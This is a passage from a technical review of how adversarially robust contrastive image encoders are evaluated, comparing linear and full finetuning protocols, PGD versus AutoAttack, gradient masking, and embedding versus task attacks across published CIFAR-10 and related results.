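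Adversarial full finetuning (AFF) uses the pretrained weights $\theta$ only as a starting point and trains everything. Jiang and colleagues minimise a loss called TRADES, where $p(x)$ stands for the class probabilities that the whole network predicts:

$$\min_{\theta,W,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(p(x), y) + 6\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

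The first term rewards correct predictions on clean images. The second penalises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions for the clean and the attacked image. After 25 epochs, the tester attacks a network whose encoder differs from the one that pretraining produced.

A fourth option, training the whole network on clean images, is missing from these comparisons. Fan and colleagues leave it out because the encoder loses its robustness when trained this way. A user who downloads a robust encoder and finetunes it in the ordinary way therefore can't rely on any of the three scores.

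### How the ranking changes between SLF and AFF

Fan and colleagues tested five pretraining methods under both SLF and AFF. One of them, AP-DPE, is an earlier self-supervised method that doesn't use a contrastive loss. The scores below are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, which is usually harsher than PGD.

| Pretraining | SLF | AFF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
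| Supervised adversarial training | 42.22% | 46.19% | 3.97 |
| AP-DPE | 16.07% | 48.13% | 32.06 |
| RoCL | 28.38% | 47.88% | 19.50 |
| ACL | 39.13% | 49.27% | 10.14 |
| AdvCL | 42.57% | 49.77% | 7.20 |

The gap between the best and worst encoders is 26.5 points under SLF but 3.6 under AFF. The supervised encoder falls from second under SLF to last under AFF, while AP-DPE rises from last to third, ahead of RoCL. AdvCL is best under both, but its lead over ACL shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.5, or 50 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, the gap between best and worst is 15.6 points under SLF and 3.1 under AFF, and the supervised encoder again falls from second to last.

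Differences in clean accuracy do not explain the wide spread under SLF. All five classifiers correctly label between 77.9% and 80.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so the representations separate the classes about equally well without an attack.

As with the ACL variants, the spread under AFF is probably narrow because the finetuning itself adds most of the robustness. Plain SimCLR has almost no robustness with a frozen encoder, but after AFF in Jiang and colleagues' test, it finished only 2.85 points behind ACL and slightly ahead of a network that started from random weights.

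The same baseline helps explain the fall of the supervised encoder. After AFF it scored 49.89% under PGD in Fan and colleagues' experiments, about the same as the 49.36% that Jiang and colleagues got from random weights. (The two papers report identical AFF results for ACL, so their recipes seem close enough to compare.) The supervised encoder had already gone through adversarial training on these images and labels, so another 25 epochs of similar training may have added little. Contrastive pretraining seems to improve robustness after AFF beyond what training on the labels achieves.

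Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven encoders, including a better-tuned supervised baseline. The spread between encoders shrank here too, from 20.3 points under SLF to 5.5 under AFF. The supervised encoder fell from second place to fifth, with 48.96%, and RoCL came last with 45.02%. The supervised encoder thus drops in rank in both studies, but whether it comes last may depend on how well it was tuned. Another reason for caution comes from *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which ranks full finetuning and linear probing separately. In its ranking for five epochs of adversarial full finetuning, the three best configurations all started from networks with robust supervised pretraining on ImageNet.

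Luo and colleagues' AFF comparison is also flawed because they changed the recipe only for their own two methods. While generating the attacks for these methods, they sent clean images through the normalisation layers for clean images. DynACL's lead over ACL under AFF is 1.1 points, small enough for this change to matter.

### What a hardened head adds

ALF can raise robust accuracy without changing the encoder, because the head determines how much each part of the representation affects the prediction. Suppose an encoder outputs (1, 0.5) for every cat and (−1, −0.5) for every dog, and an attack can shift the first number by 1.5 and the second by 0.1. A classifier trained on clean images will give the two numbers weights in the ratio 2 to 1, say 1 and 0.5, because that separates the clean points most widely. It gives a clean cat a score of 1.25, and the attack can lower that by 1.55, which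 flips the prediction. A classifier that uses only the second number gives a clean cat a score of 0.5, and the attack can lower that by only 0.1, so the prediction stays the same. ALF trains the head on attacked images, which pushes it towards the second classifier.

In real data the fragile features also carry useful information, so ignoring them tends to lower clean accuracy. Fan and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

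| Pretraining | Robust, SLF | Robust, ALF | Clean, SLF | Clean, ALF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 44.40% | 46.75% | 79.77% | 79.06% |
| RoCL | 39.54% | 43.11% | 79.90% | 77.33% |
| ACL | 42.87% | 45.40% | 77.88% | 77.71% |
| AdvCL | 50.45% | 52.01% | 80.85% | 79.39% |

A hardened head adds between 1.6 and 3.6 points and does not change the order of the four encoders. Fan and colleagues interpret AdvCL's small gain as a sign that its representations already suffice for a robust classifier. Luo and colleagues' results under AutoAttack are consistent with this interpretation, since ALF added 3.6 points for RoCL and 3.3 for ACL but changed AdvCL's score by less than 0.2. A small gain alone is not evidence of robustness, because a hardened head will also gain little if every direction in the representation is fragile and there are no robust ones to use.

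SLF and ALF rank all seven encoders in Luo and colleagues' study in the same order, but the two protocols' rankings don't always match. When Kim and colleagues trained RoCL with two architectures, the ResNet-50 was more robust with a clean head (43.56% to 40.27%), while the ResNet-18 was more robust with a hardened head (47.69% to 45.33%).

### Two ALF scores for RoCL

That 47.69% is 4.6 points higher than the 43.11% that Fan and colleagues measured for the same method, architecture and dataset. Both groups trained the head against 10-step PGD at 8/255 and tested it with 20 steps, but the remaining details differ.

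| | Kim and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs of head training | 150 | 25 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Epochs at which the rate drops to a tenth | 30, 50, 100 | 15, 20 |
| Clean accuracy, SLF | 83.71% | 79.90% |
| Robust accuracy, SLF | 40.27% | 39.54% |
| Clean accuracy, ALF | 80.43% | 77.33% |
| Robust accuracy, ALF | 47.69% | 43.11% |

The two schedules differ less than their epoch counts suggest, so the number of epochs is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Kim and colleagues' learning rate starts low and is tiny after epoch 50. Summing the learning rate over all epochs gives about 0.65 for their schedule and 1.56 for Fan and colleagues' shorter one. By this crude measure, Fan and colleagues' head had more opportunity to move, but its steps may have been too large for it to settle on a good solution.

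The encoders also seem to differ, because clean accuracy under SLF is 3.8 points lower in the rerun, and Luo and colleagues' rerun was lower still, at 77.90%. But the robust accuracies under SLF are less than a point apart, which suggests that the gap comes from how the head was trained. How the groups chose their final model can't explain the gap, because Fan and colleagues report the best model for every method and setting, which would raise their figure if anything. Neither paper varies one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the cause is still unknown.

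The gap matters for one of Kim and colleagues' main claims, that RoCL with a hardened head beats supervised adversarial training. Their supervised network scored 44.50% without a hardened head. If ALF had added the 2.35 points that Fan and colleagues measured for their supervised encoder, the network would have reached 46.85%, and RoCL's lead would have shrunk from 3.2 points to 0.8. When Fan and colleagues gave both encoders the same treatment, the supervised one led by 3.6 points.

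Reported results for ACL differ under SLF, which trains the head on clean images. Jiang and colleagues report 30.31% robust accuracy, while reruns under PGD gave 42.87% (Fan and colleagues) and 40.44% (Luo and colleagues). With an adversarially trained head, Jiang and colleagues' 44.22% is close to Fan and colleagues' 45.40%. Training the head adversarially therefore adds about 14 points in Jiang and colleagues' results and about 2.5 in Fan and colleagues'.

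Full finetuning has the same problem. Kim and colleagues finetuned RoCL with the TRADES loss and got 43.85% robust accuracy, compared with 51.35% in Fan and colleagues' AFF test. The 43.85% is even lower than the 47.69% Kim and colleagues got by adversarially training only the head, so retraining more of the network does not guarantee a higher score.

### Which normalisation statistics the test uses

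ACL stores one set of batch normalisation statistics for clean images and another for attacked images, and the tester must load one set before fitting a head. When the head was trained on clean images, the classifier was robust only with the statistics for attacked images. Jiang and colleagues ran the same comparison under the other two protocols.

| Finetuning | Statistics for attacked images: clean / robust | Statistics for clean images: clean / robust |
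|---|---|---|
| SLF | 79.76% / 30.31% | 91.02% / 0.20% |
| ALF | 74.22% / 44.22% | 82.63% / 0.28% |
| AFF | 82.19% / 52.82% | 82.46% / 52.36% |

A hardened head can't make up for loading the statistics for clean images. It correctly classifies only eight more of the 10,000 test images under attack, and it lowers clean accuracy by 8.4 points.

After AFF, the choice makes a difference of 0.46 points, because finetuning adapts the weights and the normalisation together. A tester who used only AFF could therefore load the fragile version of ACL without noticing. This comparison understates the value of robust pretraining, since both versions share weights that were trained against attacks. SimCLR, which was pretrained without attacks, scored lower.

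AdvCL complicates the choice further by storing separate statistics for clean views, images attacked through the contrastive loss, and images attacked through the pseudo-label loss.

### Whether to freeze the encoder

Fan and colleagues argue for SLF. They want the robustness to come from pretraining, so that a user can add a linear classifier and get a robust system without running any attacks. If that is the goal, the test should not change the encoder. SLF is also faster than AFF: in their experiments, 25 epochs took 2.3 minutes with SLF and 57 minutes with AFF. And because SLF fits so few parameters on clean images, robustness under a sound attack is very unlikely to come from the head.

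A poor result is harder to interpret, because the head may have relied on fragile features when more robust ones were available, as ACL's clean head apparently did in Jiang and colleagues' test. Fan and colleagues did not run ALF on AP-DPE, so its 16.07% could be due to a fragile encoder or to a head that relied on fragile features. SLF also gives an advantage to an encoder trained on the test's classes, like the supervised one, because that training has already separated those classes.

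The argument for AFF is that a practitioner who has labels and needs a robust classifier has little reason to stop at a clean linear head. AFF tests whether a pretrained encoder leads to a better final network than random weights. ACL's encoder does, by 3.5 points of robust accuracy and 2.3 of clean accuracy. It also shortens finetuning. Jiang and colleagues' network reached 47.38% after one epoch of finetuning from ACL, while a randomly initialised one needed 74 more epochs to match it. The benefit was smaller on a much larger network, a Wide-ResNet-34-10, where robust accuracy rose from 55.46% to 56.72%. The benefit can be larger when there are few labels.

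AFF is a weak measure of the encoder because most of the score doesn't depend on pretraining. AdvCL scores 49.77%, but starting from random weights gives nearly the same result. The remaining differences between encoders are so small that changes in the finetuning recipe can change their ranking. In Luo and colleagues' tests, DynACL++ beat DynACL by 1.4 points under SLF but lost to it by 0.2 points under AFF.

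The choice also affects comparisons between ordinary encoders. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared seven self-supervised models with a supervised one and found the self-supervised models generally more robust on ImageNet. For transfer to other datasets, it claims this advantage only under linear evaluation and treats finetuned models separately.

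AFF also prevents applications from sharing an encoder, although sharing is one of the main reasons to use a pretrained one. Five tasks can use the same frozen encoder with five small heads, whereas AFF requires five separate networks, each adversarially trained on its own task's labels. The robustness score of one network can't be used to judge the other four.

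## How the strength and type of attack change the score

Fan and colleagues tested their frozen encoders, each with a clean linear head, against two attacks. On CIFAR-10, AdvCL was 6.05 points more robust than the encoder from supervised adversarial training under 20-step PGD, but only 0.35 points more robust under AutoAttack. Both tests used the same pretraining, type of head, test images and budget of 8/255, so almost all of AdvCL's advantage depended on the choice of attack.

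### Why a failed attack proves little

A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and running more attacks can only lower it. For attacks $A_1, \dots, A_k$,

$$R_{\text{true}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \min_{j}\, \mathbf{1}\big[c(f(A_j(x))) = y(x)\big] \;\le\; \min_j R(A_j)$$

The share of images that the classifier gets right under every attack can be much lower than its accuracy under the strongest single attack. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 5 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves 50% robust accuracy, but together they leave 20%.

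A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The original paper had reported 96.38% under attack, and Croce and Hein's attacks lowered this to 93.96%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. The scores quoted so far for contrastive encoders have no proven lower bound, so the true values could be far below them.

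### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the tester has nothing to tune. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

One of them is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss, the usual classification loss. Unlike ordinary PGD, which keeps the same step size, APGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points (steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run). If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point it has found.

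AutoAttack also runs APGD on a different loss, targeting nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. The third component, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whereas APGD looks for the highest loss within the budget. The last component, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the classifier.

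The second loss is there because cross-entropy can mislead an attack. If $z_i$ is the raw score, or logit, that the classifier gives class $i$, and $p_i$ is the resulting probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 4, class A has 3.5 and class B has 0. Multiplying all three by 1,000 doesn't change any prediction, but the correct class now leads A by 500. The probability of A is then about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so PGD stays where it started.

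Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, doesn't depend on the scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{a - b}$$

Here $r$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $a$ and $b$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. In the example, the loss is −0.5/4, or −0.125, with or without the factor of 1,000. The problem also occurs in published networks. One defence from 2019 had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% under APGD with the targeted version of the new loss.

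Cross-entropy can fail at an ordinary logit scale too, because its gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. With the original logits, A gets 33 times as much weight as B. Suppose that an attack within the budget can reduce the correct class's lead over A by at most 0.4, which is too little to change the prediction, but can reduce its lead over B by 4.2, which is enough. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy will tend to push towards A and get stuck just short of the boundary. More steps won't help if it stays there, but an attack aimed at B will succeed.

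In Croce and Hein's averages over 43 networks, the choice of loss seems to matter more than whether the step size adapts. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left 54.84% robust accuracy, and adapting the step size lowered this to 54.00%. Keeping the steps fixed but replacing cross-entropy with the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit lowered it to 50.42%. They also found that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so they warn against judging an attack by its number of steps.

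They then ran all of AutoAttack on 49 published networks that had no random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the network's original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten points lower. The table compares Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network with three other defences on CIFAR-10, published in 2019 and 2020 by Wang and Zhang, Pang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues.

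| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

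On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three attacks that use gradients give scores within half a point of each other. Random search, which doesn't use gradients, is weaker there, as expected of an attack with less information, but it is stronger than all three on Xiao and colleagues' defence.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Xiao and colleagues' result is a typical sign of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients don't lead an attack to them. A masked network looks robust to any attack that relies on those gradients.

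Fan and colleagues take two warning signs of gradient masking from Athalye and colleagues. Either PGD's success rate stops rising as the perturbation budget grows, or more steps don't make the attack stronger. A stricter check sets the budget to 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so robust accuracy should be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that a ResNet-20 still had 16% robust accuracy in this check under one iterative attack on cross-entropy.

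Training can mask gradients unintentionally. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that the TRADES loss does this at some batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights. Jiang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues use TRADES for adversarial full finetuning (AFF), so a tester can't assume that PGD is reliable on networks finetuned this way.

A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. AutoAttack runs the same way on every network, so it can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

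AutoAttack is still the usual choice of attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust classifiers. Some recent work also uses adaptive attacks. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) introduces one for classifiers that use extra "dummy" classes as a defence. It also cites a finding that rounding errors in gradients can inflate robustness scores. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy is still sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation.

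### From PGD to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10

Fan and colleagues' results show how much a contrastive encoder's score depends on the attack. The first three columns of numbers are for standard linear finetuning (SLF), and the last gives the same difference after AFF.

| Pretraining | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Fall in points | Fall after AFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 39.54% | 28.38% | 11.16 | 3.47 |
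| AdvCL | 50.45% | 42.57% | 7.88 | 3.00 |
| ACL | 42.87% | 39.13% | 3.74 | 3.55 |
| Supervised | 44.40% | 42.22% | 2.18 | 3.70 |
| AP-DPE | 18.22% | 16.07% | 2.15 | 3.39 |

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack doesn't change the order of the five encoders under SLF, but it changes the gaps between them a lot. RoCL is 3.3 points behind ACL under PGD and 10.8 behind under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, RoCL's score falls from 18.79% to 8.66%, and AdvCL's lead over the supervised encoder shrinks from 4.26 points to 0.25. A paper that reported only PGD would therefore present AdvCL as clearly better than supervised pretraining, even though the two are about equal under AutoAttack.

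Fan and colleagues also varied the budget and the number of steps of PGD, partly to look for masked gradients, and AdvCL stayed ahead of the other encoders in every setting on CIFAR-10. But these attacks all used the same loss, so the results can't show how much of the lead would disappear with a different one.

Kim and colleagues had run a similar check on RoCL. Its robust accuracy was 40.27% with 20 steps, 39.80% with 40 and 39.74% with 100. They conclude that RoCL remains robust however many steps PGD takes. Going from 20 to 100 steps caused only 53 more errors on the 10,000 test images, whereas going from PGD to AutoAttack in Fan and colleagues' rerun caused 1,116 more. The flat scores suggest that PGD was close to the lowest accuracy it could reach with that loss. They are also consistent with one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, but the other is absent, since RoCL's accuracy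 falls to 9.55% when the perturbation budget doubles.

These results don't establish that RoCL masks its gradients. Cross-entropy may have pushed many images towards a poorly chosen class, in which case the gradients are fine and a targeted attack would account for most of the fall. The logits may be badly scaled, which is a property of the head. Or the gradients may be misleading. Separate scores for AutoAttack's four components would help to distinguish these explanations, but Fan and colleagues report only the combined score. If Square Attack lowered accuracy more than the others, as it did on Xiao and colleagues' defence, masking would be likely. If accuracy stayed near 39% under APGD with cross-entropy and fell to about 29% under the targeted version, the loss function would be the main cause.

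After AFF, which adversarially trains the whole network with labels, all five networks fall by 3.0 to 3.7 points, and RoCL no longer stands out. The cause of RoCL's large fall is therefore specific to the frozen encoder with a clean linear head. AdvCL and DeACL also fall more in that setting, DeACL by 8.6 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But ACL doesn't, so a frozen self-supervised encoder alone doesn't explain the effect.

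The size of RoCL's fall may vary from one trained network to another. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) report 43.6% for RoCL under PGD and 40.8% under AutoAttack, a fall of only 2.8 points, and 41.2% and 39.8% for ACL. Their clean and PGD scores for RoCL match, after rounding, those that Kim and colleagues published for a ResNet-50, whereas Fan and colleagues used a ResNet-18. The difference might come from the architecture or from how each group trained the encoder or the head. Until someone runs AutoAttack on both architectures with the same training recipe, the 28.38% score applies only to the RoCL network that was tested.

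Kim and colleagues also tried the Carlini and Wagner attack, which is usually a demanding test. Robust accuracy under this attack was 77.35%, 37 points higher than under PGD on the same network. PGD showed that at most 40.27% of the test images are safe at 8/255, so the 77.35% adds little information about robustness at that budget. When a paper lists a weak attack's score separately, readers can mistake it for extra confirmation of robustness.

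### Perturbations measured in other norms

So far the budget has limited the largest change to any pixel value, which is the maximum norm of the changes. A budget can instead limit the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of all changes, or the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of their absolute values. Both let an attacker change a few pixels a lot if the rest hardly change. Kim and colleagues treat $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks as unseen because RoCL's training used only the maximum norm. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are below.

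| Training | $\ell_2$, 0.25 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 7.84 | $\ell_1$, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no attack | 20.77% | 12.96% | 28.47% | 15.56% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 72.26% | 59.26% | 66.74% | 55.74% |
| TRADES | 68.07% | 57.93% | 62.93% | 53.79% |
| RoCL, clean linear head | 66.39% | 63.82% | 79.21% | 76.17% |

RoCL is ahead in three columns, and it leads supervised adversarial training by 20 points at the larger $\ell_1$ budget. Kim and colleagues say RoCL is significantly more robust to unseen attacks, except for small $\ell_1$ perturbations, but in their table the exception is the small $\ell_2$ budget.

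There are several reasons to doubt the size of this advantage. Doubling the $\ell_2$ budget lowers the supervised network's accuracy by 13 points but RoCL's by only 2.6, even though RoCL had already lost 17 points between clean images and the smaller budget. An attack success rate that nearly stops rising as the budget grows is one of the warning signs of masked gradients.

The $\ell_1$ attack on RoCL probably missed many adversarial examples. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $12/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.217$ has an $\ell_1$ norm of at most 12. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 12 can therefore use every perturbation in that $\ell_2$ ball and many others. Yet RoCL's accuracy was 76.17% under the $\ell_1$ attack and 66.39% under the $\ell_2$ attack, whose budget of 0.25 is only slightly above 0.217. For the network from supervised adversarial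 training, accuracy was 16.5 points lower under the $\ell_1$ attack than under the $\ell_2$ attack.

Even the network with no defence scored 12.96% under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.5, but the maximum-norm attack reduced its score to zero. RoCL's scores after adversarial full finetuning are also puzzling. At the larger $\ell_1$ budget, the ResNet-18 scored 56.07%, about the same as supervised adversarial training, but the ResNet-50 scored 79.22%.

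Gupta and colleagues also list RoCL's results in these norms, but their table doesn't settle the matter. They used AutoAttack only in the maximum norm and PGD for the other two, and RoCL's $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ scores again match Kim and colleagues' ResNet-50 results. Their baselines suggest that PGD was weak in this comparison. An undefended self-supervised network with 92.7% clean accuracy kept 21.1% accuracy at an $\ell_1$ budget of 12, but in another of their tables, a network with the same description and clean accuracy kept only 11.5% at a budget of 8. A larger budget can't make a network more robust, so if the two networks are the same, the attack at 12 must have missed adversarial examples.

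AutoAttack has an $\ell_2$ version, so a stronger test in that norm would be easy to run. Croce and Hein applied it to five CIFAR-10 networks at the same budget of 0.5, and the networks' reported scores fell by 0.1 to 3.9 points. Losses of that size would leave RoCL ahead, but those networks were trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, and RoCL's score fell much more in the maximum norm. RoCL's advantage in unseen norms may be real, but the published PGD scores are weak evidence for it.

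### Transferred attacks and randomised classifiers

Some attacks fail because the attacker computes them on a different network. When Kim and colleagues tested RoCL on adversarial examples made on a supervised adversarially trained network, it classified 66.76% correctly. With examples made on a TRADES network, it classified 77.33% correctly. Its accuracy was only 40.27% when attacked directly, so the two higher scores measure how well examples transfer between these networks rather than how safe RoCL is.

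Networks with no defence can do well on adversarial examples made on other networks. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, tested several versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with text. At a budget of 1/255, ordinary CLIP models kept most of their accuracy on adversarial examples made on CLIP models with other architectures. Fu and colleagues call this proxy robustness and use it to train other models, but also describe CLIP models as susceptible to adversarial attacks.

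Randomness can make an attack fail as well. Kim and colleagues built a version of RoCL that makes 30 randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each test image, averages their representations and classifies the average. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random copy gets a direction that may not work for the next. The adaptive attack, called expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many random draws $t_1, \dots, t_m$ instead:

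$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(c(f(t_i(x))), y\big)$$

Averaging over random copies raised RoCL's clean accuracy by 0.40 points and its accuracy on transferred examples by 0.10. But its robust accuracy under the adaptive attack was 33.24%, compared with 40.27% for plain RoCL under ordinary PGD. Kim and colleagues still call this reasonably robust. The random copies may have made the classifier easier to attack, or the attack may have used the averaged gradient to find examples that plain PGD misses. If plain PGD does miss such examples, the 40.27% for plain RoCL is also too high, which would fit Fan and colleagues' result under AutoAttack.

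Other randomised defences have lost much more. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to randomised classifiers by averaging 20 gradients at each step, and one defence's score fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.92%. *Auto-ART* describes a similar problem with defences that use a diffusion model (an image generator) to clean each image before classifying it. Testers had overstated the robustness of these defences by running the random cleaning only once and using flawed gradients. Versions that take a majority vote over several runs also failed.

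## Attacking the representation and attacking the task

The attacks in the previous section all work on a finished classifier. An attacker who has only the encoder can attack its representation instead. A task attack raises the loss of the encoder $f$ and task head $c$ together:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{task}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(c(f(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

An embedding attack moves the representation as far as possible and uses neither a head nor a label:

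$$\delta_{\mathrm{emb}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2$$

PGD can search for either perturbation. With linear heads, a single embedding attack partly covers every task, because the largest possible displacement of the embedding limits what any task attack can do. But an image that survives an embedding attack can still be easy to attack through the head.

### How displacement limits a task attack

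As explained for DeACL, a linear head keeps its prediction as long as an attack can't use up its margin. Write $w_k$ for the head's weights for class $k$, and $m_k(x)$ for the margin of the predicted class $y$ over class $k$ on the clean image. If an attack displaces the representation by $\Delta = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$, the margin changes by $(w_y - w_k)^\top \Delta$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this change is never below $-\|w_y - w_k\|\,\|\Delta\|$, and it equals that value only if $\Delta$ points exactly against the weight difference. Let $r(x)$ be the length of the largest displacement that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The prediction is then safe if

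$$r(x) < \min_{k \neq y} \frac{m_k(x)}{\|w_y - w_k\|}$$

The right side is the distance from $f(x)$ to the nearest decision boundary. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this criterion that holds for any pretraining method. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so an image that fails it may still be safe.

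The displacement $r(x)$ also has a meaning that doesn't depend on any particular head. Take a linear head with one output, $u^\top f(x)$, and weights of length 1. A displacement $\Delta$ changes its output by $u^\top \Delta$, which is largest when $u$ points along $\Delta$ and then equals $\|\Delta\|$. The order of two maxima doesn't matter, so

$$r(x) = \max_{\delta}\,\max_{\|u\|=1} |u^\top \Delta| = \max_{\|u\|=1}\,\max_{\delta} |u^\top \Delta|$$

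This is the largest change in output over all unit-norm linear heads. An embedding attack is therefore a task attack on the head most vulnerable for that image. A real head has the same weights for every image, and its output may hardly depend on the direction in which the representation moves most.

Suppose a two-class head has no offset and a weight difference of (1, 0), and an image has the representation (1, 0). Its margin is 1 and the boundary is at distance 1. One perturbation within the budget moves the representation by (0, 3) to (1, 3), where the margin is still 1. Another moves it by (−1.2, 0) to (−0.2, 0), where the margin is −0.2 and the prediction flips. An embedding attack returns the first perturbation because it moves the representation farther. The prediction does not change, so the tester counts the image as robust. The criterion does not guarantee robustness here, because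 $r(x)$ is at least 3 and the boundary is only 1 away.

Using cosine similarity as the distance measure would help in this example but not in general. Pulfer and colleagues minimise the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked representations, after subtracting the average representation because some encoders' outputs are not centred on zero. Without that subtraction, the harmless displacement above gives a similarity of 0.32 and the harmful one a similarity of −1, so a cosine attack would find the error. Suppose instead that the head switches class when the first coordinate drops below 0.5. Moving from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0) then changes the class but leaves the similarity at 1, while moving to (1, 1) lowers the similarity to 0.71 without changing the class.

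Real heads seem to be far from the worst case. Nern and colleagues put new linear heads on networks from supervised adversarial training. They compared the average displacement under an embedding attack with the rise in classification loss under a task attack, scaling the rise by the size of the head's weights so that the displacement is an upper bound on it. Over six combinations of encoder and dataset, the displacement was about 12 to 55 times the scaled rise in loss. In their tests, every image that met the margin criterion was robust, but so were many that did not.

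### Both attacks on the same encoders

In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of attack on the same encoders. They first tried SimCLR and SimSiam, a related method without negatives, but found the representations too poor for segmentation and depth estimation, so they used DINOv2 and its predecessor DINO. Both are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and output one vector for each patch and one for the whole image, called the class token.

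For each task, they froze the encoder and trained a linear layer on clean images, as in standard linear finetuning. They also made a more robust version of the DINO encoder by finetuning it on ImageNet with DeACL, which keeps an attacked image's representation close to the clean image's.

The embedding attack maximised how far the class token moved for classification and how far the patch vectors moved for the other tasks. The task attack for classification was PGD on cross-entropy. The one for segmentation was SegPGD, which starts with the pixels that the model still classifies correctly and gradually gives the misclassified ones similar weight. The one for depth was PGD on the depth layer's training loss. All attacks had a budget of 8/255 and took 20 steps of 2/255 from a random start.

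The table gives the results for DINO. The scores are accuracy for the first three datasets, the overlap between predicted and true regions for the next three, and the error in estimated depth for NYU-Depth, where higher is worse. The last column shows relative efficiency, a measure from Pulfer and colleagues that expresses the damage from the embedding attack as a percentage of the damage from the task attack.

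| Dataset | Encoder | Clean | Embedding attack | Task attack | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeACL | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | DeACL | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 25% |
| STL-10 | Original | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| STL-10 | DeACL | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 19% |
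| ADE20k | Original | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| ADE20k | DeACL | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 43% |
| Cityscapes | Original | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Cityscapes | DeACL | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 15% |
| PASCAL VOC | Original | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 89% |
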